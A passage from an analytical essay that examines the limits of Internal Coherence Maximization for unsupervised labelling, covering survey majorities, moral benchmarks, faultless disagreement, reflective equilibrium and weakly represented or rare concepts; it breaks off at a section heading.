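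Nigeria's leads of 33 points over active learning and 28 over random choice are too large to dismiss in this way. However, the team used one fixed random seed for all these runs, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that ICM's search can be unstable. A few runs with different seeds would show how much of those leads comes from the choice of question. The paper also explains its choice of these three countries in two ways, as the ones with the lowest scores and as the ones with statistically significant differences. Choosing countries because their differences were significant would make the repair look more dependable than it is.

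After the repair, accuracy rose in all three countries but coherence fell. Some drop in coherence is natural, because a search that has to keep certain labels can't beat the best score available without that restriction. But the rise in accuracy shows that the search had earlier settled on labels that were more coherent but less accurate for the country. Among the three ways of choosing questions, however, the one that gave the most coherent labels also gave the highest accuracy in every country. Coherence may become a better guide to accuracy once a few correct answers have pointed the search towards the right group.

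Choosing questions by uncertainty can also miss stereotypes. If the model is confident in a stereotype about Nigerians, the labels based on it will predict one another well, and the procedure will never pick them for checking. A few randomly chosen questions might expose the stereotype, even though random choice did worse in this experiment.

### What a majority label leaves out

A country that splits 95 to 5 on a question gets the same label as one that splits 51 to 49. In the second country the label is wrong for almost half of the citizens, and the assistant can't learn this from the data. When a question has three possible answers, the most common one may have only 38 per cent support. It is then false that "the majority" would give that answer, but the answer key counts the claim as true.

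Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, call it a fallacy to assume one majority answer per group, because a group's members don't all share beliefs. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which introduced OpinionQA, compares the probability a model gives each answer with the share of people who chose it, and treats no answer as correct. A model that usually predicts the majority answer can still do badly on this comparison.

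Combining the majority answers to many questions can also produce a description that fits few of a country's citizens. Suppose that 60 per cent of people give the majority answer to each of ten questions. If people's answers to different questions are unrelated, only about 6 in 1,000 give the majority answer every time. Real opinions cluster, so the true number would usually be higher, but the typical citizen would still differ from the majority on at least one question.

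The majority answers may even contradict one another. Imagine a country made up of three equal groups:

| | Lower taxes | Keep all public services | No new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each citizen has a workable view, but different majorities want lower taxes, the same services and no borrowing to cover the difference. As with the sauces, ICM might well choose labels that fit one person's views and mark one of the three claims false. Those labels would be less accurate against the answer key, though they would correctly describe a third of the citizens. Mahbub and colleagues compare coherence with reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together. That comparison suits one person's values better than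 a set of majority views, which can exist without anyone having made them consistent.

Kambhatla and colleagues tried to recover the spread of opinion within a group by asking models what percentage of the group would give each answer. Across the main models they report, telling a model which group to consider raised its average match with the survey only from 80.1 to 81.1 out of 100. They did better with a simple regression, trained on pairs of predicted and real percentages, which corrects errors such as exaggerated differences between groups. The regression improved the match in about 95 per cent of their settings, but made it worse for some groups. One to ten real distributions could be enough to train it.

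### Knowing a country without knowing its citizens

Including a respondent's country in the prompt can greatly help a model estimate national averages, but it barely helps the model predict which individuals hold which view. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the 7-billion-parameter model was given only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, its country averages were uncorrelated with the real ones (median correlation −0.03 across 42 questions). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Adding further details such as income and political leaning did not consistently improve the results.

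The match with individual citizens' answers was always near zero. Within a country, the median correlation between simulated and real answers never exceeded 0.03 in the main experiment, while an ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Matching a country's average answers more closely did not mean predicting its people better. For example, the model matched Switzerland's averages much better than Israel's (0.91 against 0.75), but it predicted individual Israelis slightly better than individual Swiss.

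Even after the rise to 0.52, the model predicted national averages less well than a simple method did. Wang averaged the survey results of a country's neighbours and got a correlation of 0.55, with a typical error less than a third of the model's. The model also ranked countries backwards on many questions whose numerical scales ran in the opposite direction from their wording. Describing the ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. ICM's claims should avoid the problem because they quote the answer in words.

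Some of the missing knowledge may be present in a model's internal activations but absent from its answers. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, studied 22 demographic groups and found that models' activations matched real opinion 52 to 66 per cent better than their output did. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) compared vote predictions from activations and from output across seven models and six national elections, and found that the activations sometimes gave better predictions.

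*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined how one 7-billion-parameter model internally represents groups that combine two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 or Asian Hindus. If two groups give similar survey answers, a model that understands them should also represent them similarly. At the best locations in the network, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for those defined by race and religion.

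The model barely used this internal map in its answers. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt with another, the predicted opinions moved by less than 2 per cent of their error. Country names had a large effect in Wang's study, but Wang measured it by correlation, which can be high when the countries are in the right order, even if the differences between them are too small. When the prompt gave only the country's name, Wang's simulated countries differed from one another only about a fifth as much as the real ones. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of groups.

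ICM relies on the probabilities of the model's next words, so it can't use knowledge inside the model that doesn't affect those probabilities. A probe could detect such knowledge, but Robbani had to train one on real survey results, which loses the advantage of labelling without people. The probe's estimates were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey results than the model's answers were, but they recovered almost nothing about which groups agreed more with a particular statement.

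A model's estimate of a group's opinions can also depend on how the estimate is obtained. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked models to write out the percentage of a group that would choose each answer. They also had the models answer as a typical member of the group and read off the probability of each answer. The two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37 per cent of questions from the World Values Survey. The written percentages were closer to the real distribution of opinion, but neither method was clearly better at finding the most common answer. So for majority labels, it may matter little which estimate ICM draws on.

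Liu and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about high scores for individual countries. When no country was mentioned, one model's written percentages matched Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, although the model had read almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, so a model that spread its percentages evenly on every question would match them well. That even spread would also make Mongolia's most common answers hard to predict.

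### Whether the opinions go together as they do in people

Mutual predictability only helps if the model knows which opinions tend to go together in a group. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this with ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They measured how strongly the answers to each pair of survey questions correlated across the groups, first in the real data and then in the answers of a small model prompted with personas. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real data.

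They also tested versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. These versions came closer to the real answers on single questions but reproduced the links between questions even less well, with a correlation of 0.09. Accuracy on single questions, which Mahbub and colleagues used to score their survey labels, can therefore improve while a model gets worse at reproducing the links. The 70-billion-parameter Llama may reproduce these links better than a small model does, but its scores on separate questions don't measure this.

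Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole people instead, treating each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point. They measured how far real Americans were from the nearest simulated person and divided this by how far they were from the nearest other real person, looking in both cases at the people who were hardest to match. A score of 1 means the simulated people match real people as well as a second sample of real people would.

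| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey, United States | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately at its real frequency | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Real frequencies plus the real links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the methods were meant to match. Even so, the language models did worse than a method that treats each answer as independent of the others. A newer 70-billion-parameter Llama tended to produce simulated people close to a typical profile, so real people with less common combinations of views had no counterpart among them.

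Other studies have found the same narrowing. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated people varied less than real ones on all 27 survey items and had only about a quarter of the real variance. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated. ICM could make this worse, because its score rises when one opinion predicts another more reliably than it does among real people.

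## Moral and political questions without an agreed answer

When the prompt names no group, ICM has to label a claim such as "The law should protect the right to bear arms" simply true or false. People disagree about this claim, and it is unclear whether any fact could settle it. An agreed answer can be missing for different reasons, which call for different labels:

| Question | Why an agreed answer is missing | Suitable label |
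|---|---|---|
| Did burglaries in the city rise last year? | Rival politicians disagree, but the police records show who is right | True or false, according to the records |
| Is Matisse a better painter than Picasso? | There may be no right answer apart from somebody's standpoint | True for some people, false for others |
| Did it rain in Lisbon yesterday? | There is a right answer, but a model without recent news can't know it | Undecided |

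A base model might give "True" a probability of about one half in every row. This would be because its training text contains confident statements on both sides about the burglaries and the painters, but nothing relevant about the rain. Developers therefore can't tell from the probability alone whether to look for better evidence, specify a standpoint or leave the claim unlabelled.

### Disagreement without a mistake

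*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2003) defines a faultless disagreement as a situation in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, so neither would seem to gain by changing her mind. Kölbel contrasts this with a dispute about how many people are in a room. Both sides of that dispute would conclude that somebody had miscounted, whereas people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't conclude that anybody has made a mistake.

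A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible:

1. Either Matisse is better than Picasso or he isn't.
2. If he is, Felicity believes something untrue. If he isn't, Olivia does.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Realists accept the conclusion, even if nobody can find out who is wrong. Some of them add that one woman can believe something false even though both followed the norms for forming beliefs. Hu (2020) defends a view of this kind in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*. Other philosophers say that Olivia and Felicity don't contradict each other, because each is only reporting her own preference. Kölbel defends a form of relativism in which the same claim can be true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's.

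If realists are right about moral claims, each claim has a correct label that a search could in principle find. If moral claims only report preferences, a label makes sense only if the prompt specifies whose preferences are meant, as a persona does. If relativism is right, "True" on its own is also an incomplete label. Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, describe the inference that a subject has no objective truths if disagreements about it are faultless. If that inference holds, gold labels on such a subject would have nothing to record.

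Moral questions are harder to classify than questions of taste. Kölbel includes moral value among the possible topics of faultless disagreement, but he takes most of his examples from taste because the intuition is strongest there. Few people would say that a defender and an opponent of slavery disagree without fault. Kölbel also points out that some disagreements on a subject can be faultless while others are not. For example, someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be wrong about whether she was the prettier of two. Political claims often combine value judgments with factual claims. "The minimum wage should rise because it won't cost jobs" contains a value judgment and a prediction that could turn out to be false.

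### Moral benchmarks that people agree on

ICM does well on moral questions that have reference answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran it with four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their first test used Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Its compilers present it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of right and wrong.

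On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels were at least 81 per cent accurate with every model. Zero-shot accuracy was barely above chance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and about 75 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels. But the paper's description of its baselines suggests that the human labels were used to fine-tune chatbot versions of the models and ICM's labels to fine-tune base versions, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

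The second test used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by moral framework. The commonsense scenarios ask whether an action was clearly wrong, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. The deontology scenarios concern duties and ask, for instance, whether not being in the mood is a reasonable excuse for skipping preparation for a meeting. The justice scenarios ask whether somebody has a good reason to claim that they deserve something. The utilitarian scenarios ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 examples of each and give these figures:

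| Accuracy before and after ICM, per cent | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65 → 86 | – | 67 → 96 |
| Deontology and justice | about 58 → 80 | below 80 → 94 | – |
| Utilitarian comparisons | 52 → 60 | 76 → 82 | 49 → 60 |

The team attributes the small utilitarian gains to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. Their own example, which compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, suggests a simpler explanation. In one he giggles whenever his sibling catches him, and in the other he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Choosing the more pleasant afternoon requires little moral theory and is closer to a question of taste, and a small model may have no single familiar rule that predicts the answers.

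The good results on the other frameworks depend partly on how the benchmark's scenarios were chosen. Several English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain labeled each one. Scenarios were kept only if enough annotators agreed, such as four out of five, and ambiguous ones were discarded. The longer commonsense cases came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly, and again only those with strong agreement were kept. High accuracy on the remaining scenarios shows that ICM can recover a consensus among people like these annotators. We don't know how it would label the discarded scenarios, which are the ones without an agreed answer.

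With five annotators and a four-out-of-five rule, the filter would keep 92 per cent of the scenarios on which nine people in ten agree, but also 38 per cent of those on which opinion is evenly split. For the evenly split scenarios, the recorded answer depends on which five people happened to respond. Norm Bank also includes commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, so the two benchmarks aren't fully independent.

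### Equal rights and equal labels

In a third test, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "women", "refugees" and "people from North Korea", to make 8,094 claims. A model made an error if it denied a group a right that the declaration gives to everyone. The base models made errors on 11.97 per cent of claims on average, their chatbot versions on 9.85 per cent, and ICM on 4.1 per cent. All the models made fewer errors when the claims said that people "should have" a right than when they said that people have it.

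On this test, the correct answer for a given right is the same for all 213 groups, so labels that treat the groups alike will usually be correct. ICM favours such labels because a model given examples in which women, refugees and Canadians have a right can easily predict the same for the next group. This helps remove prejudice, which often consists of unjustified exceptions, but it would also remove justified ones. "People from North Korea have the right to leave their country" is true under the declaration and false as a description of what the North Korean state allows. A model that answers "False" may be describing the world accurately, but the benchmark counts the answer as bias.

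ICM helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. The team doesn't explain why, but people dispute the rights of some of these groups more openly than those of, say, short people. If the training text is divided about a group, labels for other groups may be less useful for predicting what the text says about that group.

In a preprint of their paper, Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model from ICM labels on Norm Bank. They labelled 4,000 examples with ICM, trained a first reward model on them, used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples, and trained a final model on the whole set. The final model's moral judgments were 71.3 to 75.4 per cent accurate, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 71.7 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model.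 That lead is surprising if the two reward models were about equally accurate, and the team doesn't explain who or what judged the comparisons. They left the experiment out of the conference version, so it is weaker evidence than the label accuracies.

### Political claims among mathematics problems

Benchmarks with agreed answers can't show what a method does when a question has none. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims from a collection of typically liberal or conservative statements. They had the language model GPT-4o mini write a question for each statement and make sure that the statement contained only claims that can't be objectively judged correct or incorrect. One question asks how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and the answer presents that right as a fundamental part of personal liberty.

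Each method gave every item a truth score. The researchers wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low scores for incorrect ones, and scores in between for political claims. They summarized the result in a measure called relative confidence. Let G be the scores for mathematics and P the scores for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

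The variance, Var, measures how widely the scores spread. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets, so the measure gives the share of that variance which comes from spread within the mathematics scores. Suppose a method gives every correct solution a score of 1 and every incorrect solution a score of −1, in equal numbers. Its relative confidence then depends on how it scores the political claims:

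| Scores for political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 1.5 | 47% |

In the third row, the method is as confident about politics as about mathematics. In the last row, it gives liberal and conservative claims similar scores, so it favors neither side, but it still does badly on the measure because those scores are far from the ones it gives mathematical claims.

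Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60 per cent, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with ranking scores above 0.8. If the political and mathematical scores had the same average, a relative confidence below 60 per cent would mean that the political scores spread at least 82 per cent as widely as the mathematical ones. But the averages for CCS were clearly different, and it mainly separated the items by source, so its low figure is poor evidence that its scores reflect a political stance. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods separated the items by data set.

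Bootstrapped prompting, the study's stand-in for ICM that takes less compute, gives better evidence of the problem. It ranked the mathematics solutions well but was also confident about the political claims. Some of this confidence is reasonable for a model that predicts text. The prompt ends with "I think this claim is", and a writer may well be likely to add "true" after a warm statement about liberty. Developers would be mistaken to interpret the model's prediction as a judgment that the claim is correct.

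A probe can do better if people first label the claims that have no objective answer. The researchers trained one on correct labels for mathematics and a target of 0.5 for politics, and it did well on both. But the probe only had to detect that a text was political. A harder test would mix factual and normative claims on the same subject, such as "Unemployment fell last year" and "The government should spend more on jobs".

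### How an open question becomes a training signal

ICM has no label for "undecided", so a claim with a 51 per cent probability of being true and one with a 99 per cent probability both get the label "True". Fine-tuning on these labels then treats both claims as equally certain.

A claim the model is unsure about initially influences training more than one it is confident about. For a claim labelled "True", the usual loss is −log p, where p is the model's probability for "True", and the gradient with respect to the model's raw score has size 1 − p. This is 0.01 for a claim the model already considers 99 per cent likely and 0.5 for an open question at 50 per cent, which is fifty times as large. If the target were one half, the gradient for the open question would be zero.

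If the labels on open questions were random, the effects of similar claims on training would largely cancel out. ICM's labels don't cancel out, because the search chooses labels that go together. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a list of political claims coming from a liberal or a conservative author. It also assigns a 90 per cent probability to the author agreeing with a claim from their own side, and 10 per cent to the author agreeing with one from the other side. The first conservative claim is equally likely to be labelled "True" or "False", but its label largely determines the rest. If it is labelled "True", the next conservative claim has an 82 per cent chance of getting the same label, and after two such labels the chance is 89 per cent.

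The opposite set of labels, with every liberal claim true and every conservative claim false, would get the same score. ICM's random starting labels would therefore determine which of the two sets it returned. A developer who ran the search once would get a consistent set of political labels, with no indication that another run might have reversed them.

Running the search several times would expose this, because the labels on such claims would change between runs. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub and colleagues started their main searches from several random seeds but kept only the highest-scoring labelling, which hides any disagreement between runs. Repeated runs wouldn't catch every case. If the training text slightly favoured one side, the search might produce labels favouring that side every time, and they would look like settled facts.

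A reward model trained on the labels would then score one side's answers higher, and even a small difference in score can affect an assistant over many steps of reinforcement learning. If the reward model had scored both answers to an evenly divided question the same, training would not have moved the assistant toward either side.

### Coherence as a justification for moral views

One possible defence of forced labels on moral questions is that, if coherence justifies a moral view, the most coherent labelling could be the best answer available even when people disagree. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* starts from the premise that nobody can convincingly derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. Any justification must then rely on human judgments of some kind, and the question is how to use those judgments.

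The philosopher John Rawls proposed an answer called reflective equilibrium. Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, traces the name to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and describes a method for working out what to believe about subjects such as justice, morality or knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people start from considered judgments, made in circumstances suited to moral thinking. They then look for general principles that explain those judgments and extend them to new cases. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments about them.

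Suppose a woman believes that doctors should save as many lives as they can, but also that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. She can restrict the principle or change her mind about the surgeon. Either change may conflict with something else she believes, so she keeps adjusting until her principles and judgments fit together.

Qiu and colleagues think reflective equilibrium describes where a search for coherence might end. They hope to support this philosophical idea by linking coherence with accuracy. Mahbub and colleagues make the stronger claim that a specification of values is valid because its commitments fit together, not because each one is correct on its own.

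The experiments can't establish that coherence makes a group's view valid, because the results were scored against survey majorities and the preferences of types of user. Coherent labels did well because they helped to predict those answers, which is a good reason to use coherence as evidence of what a group thinks. On the same country surveys, the assistant without any examples had low accuracy even though it was highly consistent between opposite options.

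*The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) criticises the philosophers' method on similar grounds. It argues that reflective equilibrium describes our moral sensibilities but doesn't explain how moral knowledge is possible, or whether it is. The results on ETHICS fit that description well, because ICM's labels reflect what a set of annotators would say. Such labels can be valuable for training an assistant that has to take account of people's ordinary moral expectations.

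ICM also leaves out much of what Rawls had in mind. Its search changes only the labels. Any principles the model uses to predict one label from another stay fixed in its weights, whereas the woman in the example could revise her principle about saving lives. The search also doesn't distinguish considered judgments from others. A model's training text can include propaganda, jokes and angry replies alongside careful moral argument, and all of it affects the probabilities. Mahbub and colleagues caution that these probabilities are only a proxy for human values.

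### Several systems that are equally coherent

Even a perfect search for coherence may have more than one possible result. Here are three consistent views about eating animals:

| | Eating dogs is wrong | Eating pigs is wrong | Dogs and pigs matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is wrong | False | False | True |
| Both are wrong | True | True | True |
| Only eating dogs is wrong | True | False | False |

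Each row can be extended into a much larger consistent set of beliefs about animals, farming and pets. If coherence justifies a moral view, it seems to justify all three, although they can't all be right unless some form of relativism is true.

Joint coherence would choose between competing views by their probability under the pretrained model, as it chose mayonnaise in the sauce example. It would therefore pick the view that the training text makes most likely, which at best measures that view's popularity among writers. With enough labels, mutual predictability hardly takes this initial probability into account, so ICM's choice could depend on its random start.

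Philosophers who defend reflective equilibrium reply that it requires more than coherence. Baumberger and Brun argue that enough of the final commitments must have some credibility that doesn't depend on how well they fit with the rest. They add that the position must strike a stable balance between keeping the commitments people started with and meeting goals of inquiry. *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) argues that critics misunderstand the method when they accuse it of the usual faults of inward-looking coherence theories.

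These replies may save the philosophers' method, but they do little to help ICM, which starts from random labels and so has no initial commitments worth keeping. A variant that started from the model's most confident zero-shot answers would be closer to what Baumberger and Brun describe. Those answers would still get their credibility from the training text, which also gives the model its sense of what fits together. Agreement between the two would therefore be weaker support than agreement with judgments that people had reached separately.

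A related worry is circularity. Qiu and colleagues report that philosophers debate whether beliefs in equilibrium may support one another in both directions. If the claims about dogs and pigs support each other, neither may have any outside support. Mutual predictability allows this two-way support, whereas joint coherence requires the first label to have some support from the model's prior expectations.

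Considering more arguments might also reduce the number of rival views. Somebody who thinks it is wrong to eat dogs but not other animals would have to consider arguments about the intelligence of pigs, and might give up the view. But two people who started from different judgments could consider the same arguments and still disagree. Defenders can accept this by separating justification from truth, so that both people are justified even though at least one is mistaken, much as Hu describes for faultless disagreement. This is a reasonable account of moral disagreement between people, but it gives a developer no way to decide whose labels an assistant should learn from.

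Developers could supply some of the missing independent credibility by holding a few human judgments fixed during the search, as Mahbub and colleagues did with survey answers. Fixing "Slavery is wrong" and "Torturing animals for fun is wrong" would rule out moral systems that reject either claim. But all three views about dogs and pigs would remain, and if a further judgment ruled out two of them, the people who hold those two would dispute it.

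## Concepts the model represents weakly or not at all

ICM can fail on a question with a definite answer if the model barely represents the concept that the answer depends on, and this failure is easy to mistake for a success. Developers want unsupervised labels for tasks that are too hard for human annotators. Such a task may be hard because people understand the question but answer it badly, or because they lack the concept and so wouldn't think to ask the question. ICM most clearly outperformed human annotators on the first kind of task, with a question that everybody understands.

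### Guessing a blogger's gender

Wen and colleagues took posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus, in which bloggers reported details about themselves. They paired each man's post with a woman's and asked the model which was more likely to be the man's. They also hired five people to judge such pairs, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
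|---|---|
| Hired annotators, on 100 test pairs | 60% |
| Model using labels from GPT-4o | 77.0% |
| Model using ICM labels | 79.7% |
| Model using gold labels | 80.5% |

The annotators were clearly worse than the model, even with a margin of error of about ten points on their score from only 100 test pairs. On the 48 pairs they labelled as worked examples, they were right only 53.8 per cent of the time, and the model did much worse with their labels than with ICM's.

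The annotators knew what it means for a man to have written a post, but they were bad at spotting the signs, which may be small differences in vocabulary that no reader would consciously count. The prompt could name the concept, and the researchers could check the answers against what the bloggers had said about themselves. The experiment therefore shows that ICM can exceed people's accuracy on a concept they already have, but not how it would perform on one they don't.

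The pairing also gave the model some help. The researchers had to know each writer's gender to pair a man's post with a woman's, and a developer without an answer key couldn't make such pairs. The annotators had the same help, so the comparison with them is fair, but the model's accuracy on single posts might be lower.

It is also unclear how much of the result is due to ICM. In the replication by Shrivastava and colleagues, the base model was already about 15 points ahead of the annotators without any examples, leaving only about three points for a search to add. When they ran ICM's own code, the final labels were about as accurate as the annotators' answers.

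### How a concept can be weak

A model might lack a concept, or represent it in a form that a search can't easily use. Nobody seems to have run ICM on a set of concepts graded by how strongly a model represents them, so the table below gives predictions based on how the score works.

| State of the concept | What a search for consistent labels would probably return |
|---|---|
| Absent | Labels that follow some other concept, or the same label for nearly everything |
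| Present but faint | The model's own uncertain guesses, or labels that follow a clearer concept |
| Scattered over several features | Labels that follow the most prominent of those features |
| Present, but nearly every example has the same label | That label for every example |

If the model doesn't represent the concept, the true labels are as unpredictable to it as coin tosses, as the even-letters labels were. Labels that follow any familiar concept score much higher, so the search favours them over the true labels. The result may look more orderly than a correct labelling would.

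Failure is harder to notice when the model represents a concept weakly than when it doesn't represent it at all, because the search can still find partly correct labels. Suppose a model leans towards the right answer on 60 of 100 examples, always with a confidence of 0.6, and that seeing other labels doesn't help it. The true labels score −67, because 40 of them go against its guesses, while its own guesses score −51. The search would therefore prefer labels that are 60 per cent accurate to labels that are all correct, and the higher score wouldn't reveal the errors.

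Larger models should have fewer faint concepts, and the results on TruthfulQA fit this. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM's labels worked about as well as gold labels, but with the 8-billion-parameter version they did moderately worse. If the smaller model had merely known fewer facts, its accuracy would have dropped with both kinds of label. The gap between them suggests that it also had more trouble working out which judgment the task called for, since gold labels can show a model that. (The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, which did worse with ICM's examples than without them on opinion data, may have had the same trouble.)

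Qiu and colleagues found a related trend with model size. They used Qwen3 models of various sizes to measure how coherent eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions were, then compared the results with the chatbots' rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Agreement between coherence and ranking improved most with size when the measuring model was a pretrained model, and least when it had been trained as a chatbot. However, the comparison covered only eight chatbots, and votes are an imperfect measure of truth.

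Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude, and most scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, one of chat responses and one of mathematics. The exception was a model based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 human labels, which reached 66 per cent. The researchers say that unsupervised methods can't go beyond what is already latent in a model, so good outside labels will sometimes work better. They expect this to change on tasks where future models are far better than people.

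ICM can fail on a concept even when it is common in the training text. The sun must appear in an enormous number of texts, but ICM still failed on the sun poems because nothing in the task pointed to the sun. A model may represent some concepts weakly because its training text seldom mentions them, but this is hard to check for Llama, since outside researchers can't search its training text. Wen and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted to know whether their benchmarks had appeared in it.

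Training a model on more unlabelled text might strengthen a concept it represents weakly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this in experiments where a large model learned from a smaller model's flawed labels. Before training the large model as a reward model, the researchers trained it to predict the conversations and responses in the data, ignoring which responses people had preferred. They measured what share of the gap the large model closed between the small model's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. The extra training raised that share by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained clues about quality. ICM could use the same extra training, but it would probably do little for a concept that the texts don't express.

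### A concept in pieces

CCS and PCA need a single direction in the activations to represent the whole concept. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a rough idea of how often that fails. On a selection of language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 per cent accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. The researchers conclude that the final activations don't represent most of these tasks in a fully linear way, though part of the difference could come from fine-tuning teaching the model something new.

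ICM can do better here in principle, because it uses the model's next-word predictions, which can combine many features. But the labels that are easiest to predict still score highest. Suppose the task is to find bad arguments, and the model is much better at recognising personal attacks than circular reasoning. Labels that mark only personal attacks may score higher than labels that mark both, and the search would then return labels that leave out circular reasoning.

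Fine-tuning on flawed labels can make such a concept easier to read from a model's activations. When the researchers first fine-tuned the large model on the small model's labels and then trained a linear probe on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78 per cent, which closed 60 per cent of the gap. If ICM's labels have the same effect, developers could fine-tune on them and then use a small set of correct labels to find the concept in the resulting model, though somebody would still have to supply those correct labels.

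### When nearly every example is the same

Many uses in AI safety involve looking for something rare, such as a malicious command among thousands of safe ones. The model may represent the difference well, but the data contain very few examples of the rare kind.

For example, a set of 200 command sequences might contain two malicious ones. If the search labels everything "safe", the model might give each label a probability of 0.995, and the log probabilities would sum to −1.0. With the true labels, the model sees only one other malicious example when it predicts each of the two. If it gives those two labels a probability of 0.3 and the safe ones 0.99, the sum is −4.4. The all-safe labelling therefore scores higher, and it is 99 per cent accurate despite missing both malicious sequences. ICM's consistency rules are meant to prevent this collapse, but they can't do so here because unrelated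 command sequences never contradict each other.

Turning the task into comparisons would restore the balance between true and false claims. If the data include both "A is more suspicious than B" and the reverse, exactly half of the claims are true. But with two malicious sequences in 200, about 98 per cent of random pairs contain only safe ones. The search would have to label those pairs by some other property, perhaps length or complexity, and might then apply the same rule to the few pairs that include a malicious sequence.

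Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from none to all, then tested whether probes trained with each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. CCS and PCA should have failed at both extremes. Each solution appears once with the answer "Yes, it is correct" and once with "No". If every solution is wrong, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true. Subtracting the averages of the "Yes" and "No" groups, which is supposed to remove the effect of the final word, should then also remove the difference between true and false.

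Both methods got significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but did as well as with balanced data or better when every solution was incorrect. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Incorrect solutions may vary in how obviously wrong they are, which would give the probe some variation in correctness to detect, while correct solutions may be more alike. If so, a training set doesn't need both labels as long as the concept varies by degree among its examples.

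On the command sequences described earlier, the methods without correct labels did poorly when nearly every training sequence was safe. The probe trained on number comparisons had done well with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but scored only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version, where training on a balanced set gave 0.75. The smaller model did represent some of the difference between safe and malicious commands, but training on unbalanced examples or on labels from an easier task failed to recover it.

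Canavan and colleagues suggest first labeling the data with a rough classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and then resampling it to balance it better. This could work if the rough labels identify at least some of the malicious sequences. But if the model's first guesses follow a more prominent concept, the resampled data will be balanced on that concept instead. These experiments used prompting methods and probes, so how well ICM would perform is uncertain.

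### What people would believe

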